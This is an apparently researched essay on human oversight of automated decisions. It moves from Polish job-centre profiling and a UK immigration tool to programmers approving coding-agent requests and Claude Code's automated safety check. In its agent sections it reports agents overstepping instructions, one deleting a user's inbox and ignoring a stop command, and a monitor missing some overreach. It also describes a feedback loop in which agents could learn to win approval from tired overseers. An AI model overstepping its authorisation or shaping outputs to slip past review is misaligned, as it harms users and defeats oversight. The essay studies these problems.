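In 2015 the ministry told job centre directors that counsellors had changed the proposed profile in 0.58% of cases. A later estimate was higher, but still below 4%. Counsellors knew they could disagree, since 49.3% of them had done so at least once.

A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded all such changes, and the ministry could inspect them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska give this as one reason counsellors were reluctant to change profiles. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider results in detail, and also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

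Counsellors had little time for each case. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and that December the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. If a justification took three minutes to write, changing a profile would have made the average case take over 50% longer.

The ministry's handbook also did little to encourage counsellors to override the scoring. It said they could change a client's profile if the client's attitude did not match their answers. This treats overriding mainly as a way to guard against dishonest clients, and only secondarily as a way to correct bad scoring.

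Accepting profile III could also save work later. Staff at one job centre met people with this profile as rarely as twice a year, compared with up to once a week for those in profile II. One counsellor considered this a big advantage because "I don't have to take care of them", which left more time for people she thought she could help.

### What an override rate of 0.58% can show

A low override rate does not prove over-reliance, because the outputs might nearly all have been right. It does set a minimum, though, for any given share of wrong outputs. If r is the override rate and p is the share of outputs that are wrong, with p at least as large as r, then

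over-reliance ≥ 1 − r ÷ p

Over-reliance is at its minimum when counsellors override only wrong outputs. With an override rate (r) of 0.58%, over-reliance must be at least 42% if 1% of the profiles were wrong, and at least 88% if 5% were. If only 0.58% were wrong, counsellors could have caught them all.

Nobody recorded the correct profile for each person, so p is unknown, but there are good reasons to think it was well above 1%. In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found that the data on unemployed people were unreliable, and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to prior assumptions instead of the results of their analyses. The ministry had originally wanted 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. Its designers adjusted the formula to get close to that split, which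 did not necessarily reflect what individuals needed.

The records also leave out some disagreement. Counsellors could influence the result through the answers they chose, and sometimes they had little choice but to interpret. For example, the list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor entered "too much competition" if she thought the lack of an address put employers off. Staff also described making sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the automatic score. The software would record a steered result as agreement, although the counsellor had in effect overruled the algorithm, and nobody had to write a justification. This may have helped some clients and harmed others.

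Other counsellors may have thought a profile was wrong but left it alone to avoid the paperwork. That would be over-reliance but not automation bias, because they did not believe the output. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that research on oversight has focused on cognitive limits and neglected the circumstances caseworkers work in. Her study of the Polish system identifies policy, organisational, professional and technological influences on their oversight.

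In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted it changed. Yet counsellors changed fewer than 1% of its results, at the rate reported in 2015. Like the students in Skitka's flight simulator, they followed a system they had a low opinion of, but the students, unlike the counsellors, did not have to write anything when they disagreed.

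### How profiling ended

Institutions outside the job centres exposed most of the system's faults. The ministry kept the scoring rules secret until the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, won access to them in court. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that profiling was ineffective and could discriminate. The rules scored women differently from men, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III.

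Poland's Human Rights Commissioner then challenged the law before the Trybunał Konstytucyjny, the country's constitutional court, which ruled on 6 June 2018. The court objected that a government regulation, not an act of parliament, had determined which personal data the tool could use. The government could have tried to fix this by moving the list of data into the act, but it abolished profiling instead, and the practice ended in 2019. The court did not base its judgment on whether counsellors had been able to oversee the system properly.

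### Recommending immigration cases

The Home Office's tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), applies "business rules" to migrants' records and produces a prioritised list of cases in which staff might take immigration action. Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained internal documents about IPIC, says the training materials mention recommendations on deportation, immigration bail conditions, and the scheme that lets EU citizens stay in the UK.

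Privacy International published documents with its *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, including redacted reference manuals for caseworkers and managers, and a training guide. Based on these documents, the group reports that officials must give an explanation if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept it. Accepting a recommendation means agreeing that the proposed immigration action is appropriate, so in a deportation case the choice that takes less work also moves a person closer to removal.

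During a dispute over a freedom of information request, the Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that a member of staff considers every IPIC recommendation and can accept or reject it, and that "there are no targets on levels of accept and rejects". It added that IPIC only makes recommendations and is not an automated decision-making tool.

If that is accurate, officials don't face the kind of pressure that naviHealth's staff described. But the objection about explanations remains, because an official without a target still has to write one to reject a recommendation. The Home Office could reasonably argue that managers need to know why staff reject recommendations, since the reasons may reveal a faulty rule. A short list of reasons to tick would provide much of that information with less effort. The Home Office could also ask for a reason for accepting, at least where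 the recommendation is deportation.

Two later developments do not seem to have changed the procedure. In November 2024 the ICO (2024) decided that the Home Office could withhold parts of IPIC's business rules under an exemption that protects immigration controls. On 18 August 2025 Privacy International filed a complaint with the ICO about IPIC and another tool, which reviews electronic monitoring. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* alleges that migrants appear to be subject to automated decisions without adequate human review. According to Computer Weekly, the complaint could lead to a ban on unlawful use of the tools. The ICO does not appear to have announced a decision.

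There also seem to be no public figures on how often officials reject IPIC's recommendations, or how many accepted recommendations were wrong. The documents are good evidence that disagreeing takes more work, but they can't show how much difference the extra work makes.

### An experiment with one extra step

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, isolated the effect of making disagreement take more work. They recruited 2,784 people online and showed each of them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as a company's direct emissions for 2020, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. A randomly chosen half of participants also had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as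 incorrect.

| Setting | To agree | To disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Keep the proposed profile | Choose another profile and type a justification, which the software registers |
| IPIC | Accept, with no explanation | Reject and explain why |
| Experiment, half of participants | Mark the figure as correct | Mark the figure as incorrect |
| Experiment, other half | Mark the figure as correct | Mark the figure as incorrect and enter the right one |

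The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. People who had to enter the right figure rejected significantly fewer suggestions overall and accepted more of the wrong ones. Beck and colleagues show the size of these changes only in a plot, and describe people's avoidance of the extra work as "a weak tendency".

According to the abstract, the requirement degraded people's engagement. But it also made them reject fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% versus 66% (p = 0.028). People judged four wrong figures and three right ones. Because they accepted more of the wrong ones, the share of right figures they rejected must have fallen by about five points or more to raise accuracy by two points. The gain in accuracy disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and time taken, so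 it may not be real. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that the extra step reduced overall accuracy.

One explanation is that when disagreeing takes effort, people need more doubt before they intervene, whereas a warning may lower the amount they need. Suppose having to justify disagreement in writing has this effect on the overseer in the earlier worked example, without making them worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. If the share of wrong outputs they catch falls from 40% to 25%, then under the same signal detection model the share of right outputs they spoil falls from 2% to about 0.7%. Total errors fall from 49 to about 44, even though over-reliance rises.

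Here, requiring extra work to disagree makes the overseer miss 7.5 more wrong outputs but spoil about 12.7 fewer right ones, so it does more harm than good if a miss is at least 1.7 times as bad as a needless change. Wrongly deporting somebody is surely far worse than leaving a case for another official to review. In a job centre, wrongly putting somebody in profile III could deprive them of almost all help, while a needless move from profile III to profile II might waste a training place.

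The extra step may also have worked as a check. A participant who doubted a correct figure had to search the table for a better one and might have found that the AI was right. Similarly, a caseworker who has to justify an objection in writing could realise that it is weak. This is the best argument for asking for reasons, but it applies equally to agreement, because someone who has to explain why a person belongs in profile III may discover that they don't know.

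It is unclear whether the effect would be the same size among caseworkers. Typing a number is much less trouble than writing a justification that a ministry might inspect, so the effect in a job centre could be larger. On the other hand, participants earned £1.95 for the task and had no client in front of them. The experiment also had no group working without suggestions.

Effort was probably not the main obstacle. Participants corrected 82% of figures with a spelling mistake, such as two confused digits, but only 31% of those that did not fit the definitions in the instructions. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no significant difference. Neither did making the first three suggestions wrong, although an early failure had helped Reichenbach's students, who were perhaps better trained to recognise one.

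Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. At least a week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered a survey about AI. Those with a less favourable view caught more wrong figures, and were more accurate overall even though they also rejected more correct ones. But four in seven suggestions were wrong, which favours suspicious people. In Vinas's study, physicians' attitudes to AI did not predict how far they followed its labels, which is another reason not to select overseers by their opinions of AI.

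Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the ones the first group rejects. A job centre could do something similar by letting counsellors flag a doubtful profile with one click and having a colleague review it. Somebody would still have to do the work, but it wouldn't fall to the counsellor who noticed the problem, who would then have less reason to keep quiet.

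### Overseers who do not simply defer

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested whether people follow an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a person, as they would if they deferred to algorithms as such. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with information from another source that should have made them doubt it. They did not follow the algorithm significantly more than the expert in any of the experiments.

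The result fits what Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued about physicians. It is evidence against special deference to machines, but not against over-reliance, since people may accept wrong advice from machines and humans equally often.

In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about the group the person concerned belonged to. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and found it was no stronger for the algorithm's advice than for the expert's. An overseer with this tendency might correct many of an algorithm's errors and still let through the ones that harm an unpopular group. Polish job centre staff tended to believe that most people in profile III had registered only to get free health insurance. A counsellor who believed this would have had little reason to question a result that put someone in that profile.

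The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It followed soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to police childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more aware of discrimination and algorithmic bias. If they are right, awareness can change what overseers do, at least when it is this vivid and concerns a specific kind of error. But the civil servants may differ from the earlier participants in other ways, and exposure to the scandal wasn't randomized. The experiment also doesn't show how long any such effect lasted.

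Overseers sometimes correct an AI more than they would correct a person. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos ran a preregistered experiment, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, in which education experts reviewed recommended grades for the same student work. The researchers told some experts that the grades came from an AI and others that they came from a human grader. Parker (2026) reports in *Humans Monitoring AI*, a news article about the experiment, that experts who thought a grade too harsh raised it more if they believed an AI had given it. They apparently felt freer to overrule an AI's harsh grade than a human's.

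Parker reports a fairness gap that was 22% larger under the AI label, but defines the gap inconsistently, so the figure is hard to interpret. The article also doesn't report whether the experts' changes made the grades more accurate. If the harsh grades were correct, raising them would be under-reliance.

These experiments suggest that whether overseers defer to AI depends on what the output recommends, whom it affects and how much work it takes to disagree. An agency that measured only an average rate of over-reliance could miss these differences. It would learn more by comparing how often staff overrule harsh and lenient outputs, and by checking whether the rates differ between groups of people.

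### Whether oversight rules protect bad algorithms

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and found that the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies therefore give governments a false sense of security about using flawed algorithms, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. For example, an agency can blame a bad decision on the caseworker who approved it.

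Polish officials could say that counsellors had the final choice, and the Home Office does say that staff can reject any recommendation. Readers can't tell from either statement whether the rules behind the tools' output are any good.

Green would shift the burden to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Under this standard, a ministry would have had to test, for instance, whether counsellors could catch unsuitable profiles in a five-minute interview.

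Others would keep human oversight but demand more of it. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, a legal paper from December 2024, argues for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control is effective, and accepts that without such assessment oversight could worsen the effects on people. This is close to Green's position, except that testing continues after the system is in use, which matters because caseloads grow and staff become used to a system. The EDPS recommends more time for overseers and protection from reprisals, which assumes that many could do the job under better conditions. The Polish evidence offers some support for this, since the ministry had created several of the obstacles there and could have removed them.

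Green's proposal is difficult to carry out because the public can't review rules that agencies keep secret. The Polish parliament approved profiling, but the act did not contain the scoring rules, and the ministry was well into developing them before it published a draft law. In the UK, the regulator has allowed the Home Office to keep some of IPIC's rules secret. Agencies would have to disclose much more for democratic approval to be meaningful, and they would probably object, as both governments did, that people would use the information to evade the rules.

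A review before adoption also cannot anticipate every case. A better questionnaire would have included homelessness among the obstacles to work, but it would have left out something else. A counsellor would still have needed to notice the omission and be free to change the result.

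## Software agents: people who approve one request after another

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a goal in plain language, such as fixing a bug, and pursues it by editing files and running commands on a programmer's computer. Many agents ask for permission before each potentially risky step. A programmer may see dozens or hundreds of these requests a day, nearly all harmless. Rejecting one usually takes a single click, with no written justification and no quota for agreement, so the programmer can disagree more easily than the counsellors in Poland's job centres could.

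### Why specialists stop reading

A typical request is to run the project's tests or delete a temporary folder. If the programmer approves, the work continues, almost always without a problem. Someone who approves without reading gets the same result sooner. Suppose that reading a request properly takes 15 seconds and that one request in 2,000 is dangerous. The programmer would then spend more than eight hours reading for every dangerous request. By the logic of Dell'Acqua's model, skipping most of that reading is sensible if a mistake would waste an hour's work, but not if it would destroy a database that customers depend on. Programmers who do read the requests may still overlook a dangerous one, because people tend to miss things they rarely encounter.

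Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue when people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic reports elsewhere that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which gives them plenty of time to form this habit.

Many of these overseers are specialists. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 44% had worked in IT for more than ten years. Among those who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher because the answers were self-reported.

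They also know which requests are risky. In the same survey, 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data. But knowing this did not keep them attentive. One interviewee worried about permissions until the requests began to look alike, and said, "after that, I stopped caring". Another said that with a deadline three hours away, "I'm not going to read anything". A third became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents, much as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspected Dutch officials did after the benefits scandal. But this is one person's account, and nobody measured whether the caution lasted.

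Saving attention for requests that look dangerous is a reasonable strategy, but it fails when a dangerous request looks routine. Most products show a raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies as the least informative kind of prompt. A request to run a setup script looks ordinary, but approving it means approving all the code in the script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the files, which users could not have learned from knowing more about automation bias.

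### What a 97% approval rate means

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like the override rate in Poland, the approval rate doesn't measure over-reliance, because nobody knows how many requests deserved rejection. Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, and takes this as a sign that they scrutinise plans more. That probably explains part of the difference, but a plan also gives people much more to disagree with than a request to run the tests.

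A better measure comes from an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers rejected it, an over-reliance rate of 86%. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more requests.

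This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue so far, but it has weaknesses. The testers worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they had little to lose. Anthropic doesn't explain how the researchers chose when to show the dangerous command. Unless the timing was random, the people who had reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers rejected. It published the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check.

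People did far better in a study with fewer requests. Ting Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and similar tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Judging by the published differences between groups, participants who reviewed each action individually blocked about 60% of those seven. The tasks and people differed too much for a close comparison with Anthropic's testers, but the study suggests that ordinary people can review requests moderately well when there are few of them and more than a third are bad.

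Many Claude Code users no longer see most requests. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some knowingly accept a risk to avoid hundreds of interruptions, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes. This failure differs from automation bias because a person can't misjudge a request they never see.

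### Watching and stepping in

Experienced users let agents run without manual approval more often, but they also interrupt them more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

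Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, the experienced users' method may be better, because a person who isn't clicking through trivial requests can pay attention to the overall direction of the work.

The other interpretation is that people are gradually giving up oversight and the extra interruptions don't make up for it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, stresses that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Even at the higher rate, they leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. The interruptions also aren't mainly about safety. In Anthropic's sample, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases,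 and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the list of reasons has no category for stopping a dangerous action.

The rise could also have more ordinary causes. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings steer new users towards approving each step. A new user who dislikes a step can reject the request, but someone who has turned off approval requests has to interrupt, so some interruptions may simply replace rejections. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusual, and may have supervised differently from the start.

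Watching an agent is close to the monitoring that Bainbridge thought people do badly, and 32% of the people in Salerno's survey said they watch less closely once an agent has proved reliable. A person who is watching can also step in too late. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public programming interface are irreversible, so such cases should be uncommon. At that rate, though, an agent that takes 1,000 actions in a day would take eight that nobody could undo.

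Usage logs can't show which interpretation is right, because they don't record which actions were wrong. Researchers would need to compare the share of harmful actions people stop in time when they approve each step with the share they stop when they watch. The cleanest test would randomly assign programmers to approve or watch on the same tasks, with some harmful actions planted in a safe environment. If the watchers caught as many as the approvers, that would support Anthropic's interpretation. The test should also count the harmless actions people stop. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) uses a similar design to compare ways of displaying requests, with 80 volunteers each judging 12 requests, some unsafe and some legitimate. Following the same programmers for a year would show whether they catch a smaller share of harmful actions as they gain experience.

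Anthropic also concludes that regulations requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its experiment with paid testers supports this. But poor results from step-by-step approval don't show that watching the agent works well. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) that a pause button helps only if the user can tell what the agent has done and when to press it.

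### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that working with agents wears away the concentration, critical judgement and task knowledge needed to oversee them. They summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". They worry that this harm lasts longer than a lapse of attention during a session, which may recover after a night's sleep. An agent also produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, while the user has to pursue their own goal, judge each step and foresee its consequences. Most people resort to shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes. As they write less code themselves, they also become less able to spot a bad step.

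Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. Companies often train and evaluate AI systems using people's reactions, including approvals. A tired overseer approves confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. If the company counts those approvals as successes, the next version of the agent will produce more such summaries and plans, making careful review even less likely. Salerno and colleagues support one step in this argument, because their interviewees often approved out of habit or haste, which would make their approvals a poor signal for training. Mitchell and colleagues call the full loop "potential" and offer no measurements of it.

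The evidence for lasting harm is also less direct than their summary implies. It includes studies of clinicians and essay writers, and programmers' accounts in blogs and online forums. Most of it is about people who used AI to do their work, not people who supervised it. A programmer who lets an agent write all the code will get out of practice whether or not the agent asks for permission. If so, reducing the number of requests would relieve fatigue but not prevent the loss of skill.

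Mitchell and colleagues argue against expecting people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They also argue that better explanations and logs won't solve the problem, because explanations demand attention that is already in short supply. A survey by Salerno and colleagues supports this, since 42% of respondents sometimes cut short or skip the agent's stated reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. But 58% want permanent records of what the agent did, which would at least let them check later, when they are less hurried.

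The paper proposes measures for the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them, but tests none of them. The research it cites comes mostly from other fields.

| Proposal | Who would act | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Have people record their own view before seeing the agent's | Agent's developer | Tested on lay people, doctors and trainee teachers, with mixed results |
| Ask a question before a risky approval, such as what assumption it rests on | Agent's developer | Related experiments on writing and searching with AI |
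| Plant known errors and see whether people catch them | Organisation | Established in airport screening; Anthropic's experiment used the method to measure oversight, not to improve it |
| Enforce breaks, and rotate people between tasks | Organisation | Older research on vigilance and on monitoring automation |
| Train people to notice when their attention is flagging | Organisation | Skitka's lesson for students in a flight simulator is the nearest test in this field |
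| Stop rewarding volume, and keep reviewers independent of those who benefit from approval | Organisation | Workplace cases more than experiments |
| Track whether people request more evidence when the stakes rise | Organisation | New and untested |
| Track whether the agent's style changes as its overseer tires | Either | New and untested |

Training people to notice their own lapses is the proposal closest to the AI Act's idea of awareness, but someone who has stopped paying attention will find it hard to notice. Planted errors and enforced breaks look more promising because they don't depend on the overseer's judgement at the time. However, Mitchell and colleagues warn that tracking overseers is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance.

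### The cost of a pause

Companies sell agents as a way to save time, but each pause for review reduces the saving. Under Claude Code's old default, users couldn't start a large task and walk away, which Anthropic's launch notice, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, described as a drawback. The delay is often much longer than the reading time, because the agent sits idle until somebody notices the request. If it asks 20 times during a task and the user takes two minutes to respond each time, the task takes 40 minutes longer.

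Customers want fewer pauses too. One of Salerno's interviewees said that clicking something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes running three or four sessions at once and checking in when needed, which would be impossible if each session kept stopping. Passi and Singh observe that companies market agents as seamless, but oversight needs deliberate friction. If users review every action, the agent loses much of its value, and if they can see or control too little, they oversee it only in name.

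Anthropic reports that users who adopted its automated check under its business plans submit about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes that colleagues review before accepting). These users chose to adopt the check, so they may have been more productive anyway. If the gain is real, reviewers also have about 25% more finished work to review. Salerno and colleagues cite a study which found that pull requests written partly by AI received fewer recorded comments and reviews than those written only by people, and that teams accepted them faster. So people who save time on approving steps don't necessarily spend it checking results.

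The incentives are not as bad as the health insurers' were, since a programmer who approves a destructive command may lose their own work. But the command can also harm colleagues or customers, who have no say in how carefully the programmer reads the request.

### Fewer requests, better chosen

One way to reduce requests is a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent can act freely but can't reach anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. The user still has to set the boundary correctly and decide whether to allow anything beyond it. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring.

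Another option is to approve a plan rather than each step. People seem to engage with plans, since they reject many of them. But someone still has to notice if the agent departs from the plan.

Yan had some participants set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule allowed the action, blocked it or made the agent ask first. This cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9. Yet these participants blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, 20 percentage points less than participants who were asked about every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the requests. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Perhaps having set rules made them feel protected, but the groups' screens differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Reducing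 the number of requests evidently isn't enough if the remaining ones are no easier to judge.

Automated screening goes furthest in replacing the user's approval. In Claude Code's auto mode, the default on several plans since August 2026, reading files and editing within the project need no check, because users can review and reverse those edits. A separate AI model screens riskier actions. A fast first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders those flags. The model receives the user's instructions and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't influence its decision as it might influence a person's. If the model blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

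In the experiment with paid testers, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). It did worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, missing about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user who wrote "clean up the PR" had not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Part of the overseer's job is therefore now to state precisely, at the start of the task, what they are authorising.

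Adding a person who reviews every action would barely help. The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through, which would raise the combined catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only the flagged actions might do better. Suppose ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous. If the check caught 89% of them and had the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured on its employees' work, it would flag about nine dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. Nearly one in five of the requests the person saw would then be dangerous, instead of one in a thousand. That is closer to the conditions in which Yan's participants did fairly well, though nobody seems to have tested this arrangement with programmers.

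Results from real use also favour screening, but less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the people or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

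When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it conceded that the feature was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Its later experiment found that few people are that careful, at least in a test environment. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The engineer with several parallel sessions similarly goes back to step-by-step review when the work affects other teams. The experiment could not test how well people return to reviewing after weeks without reviewing requests, because its participants had been reviewing them all along.
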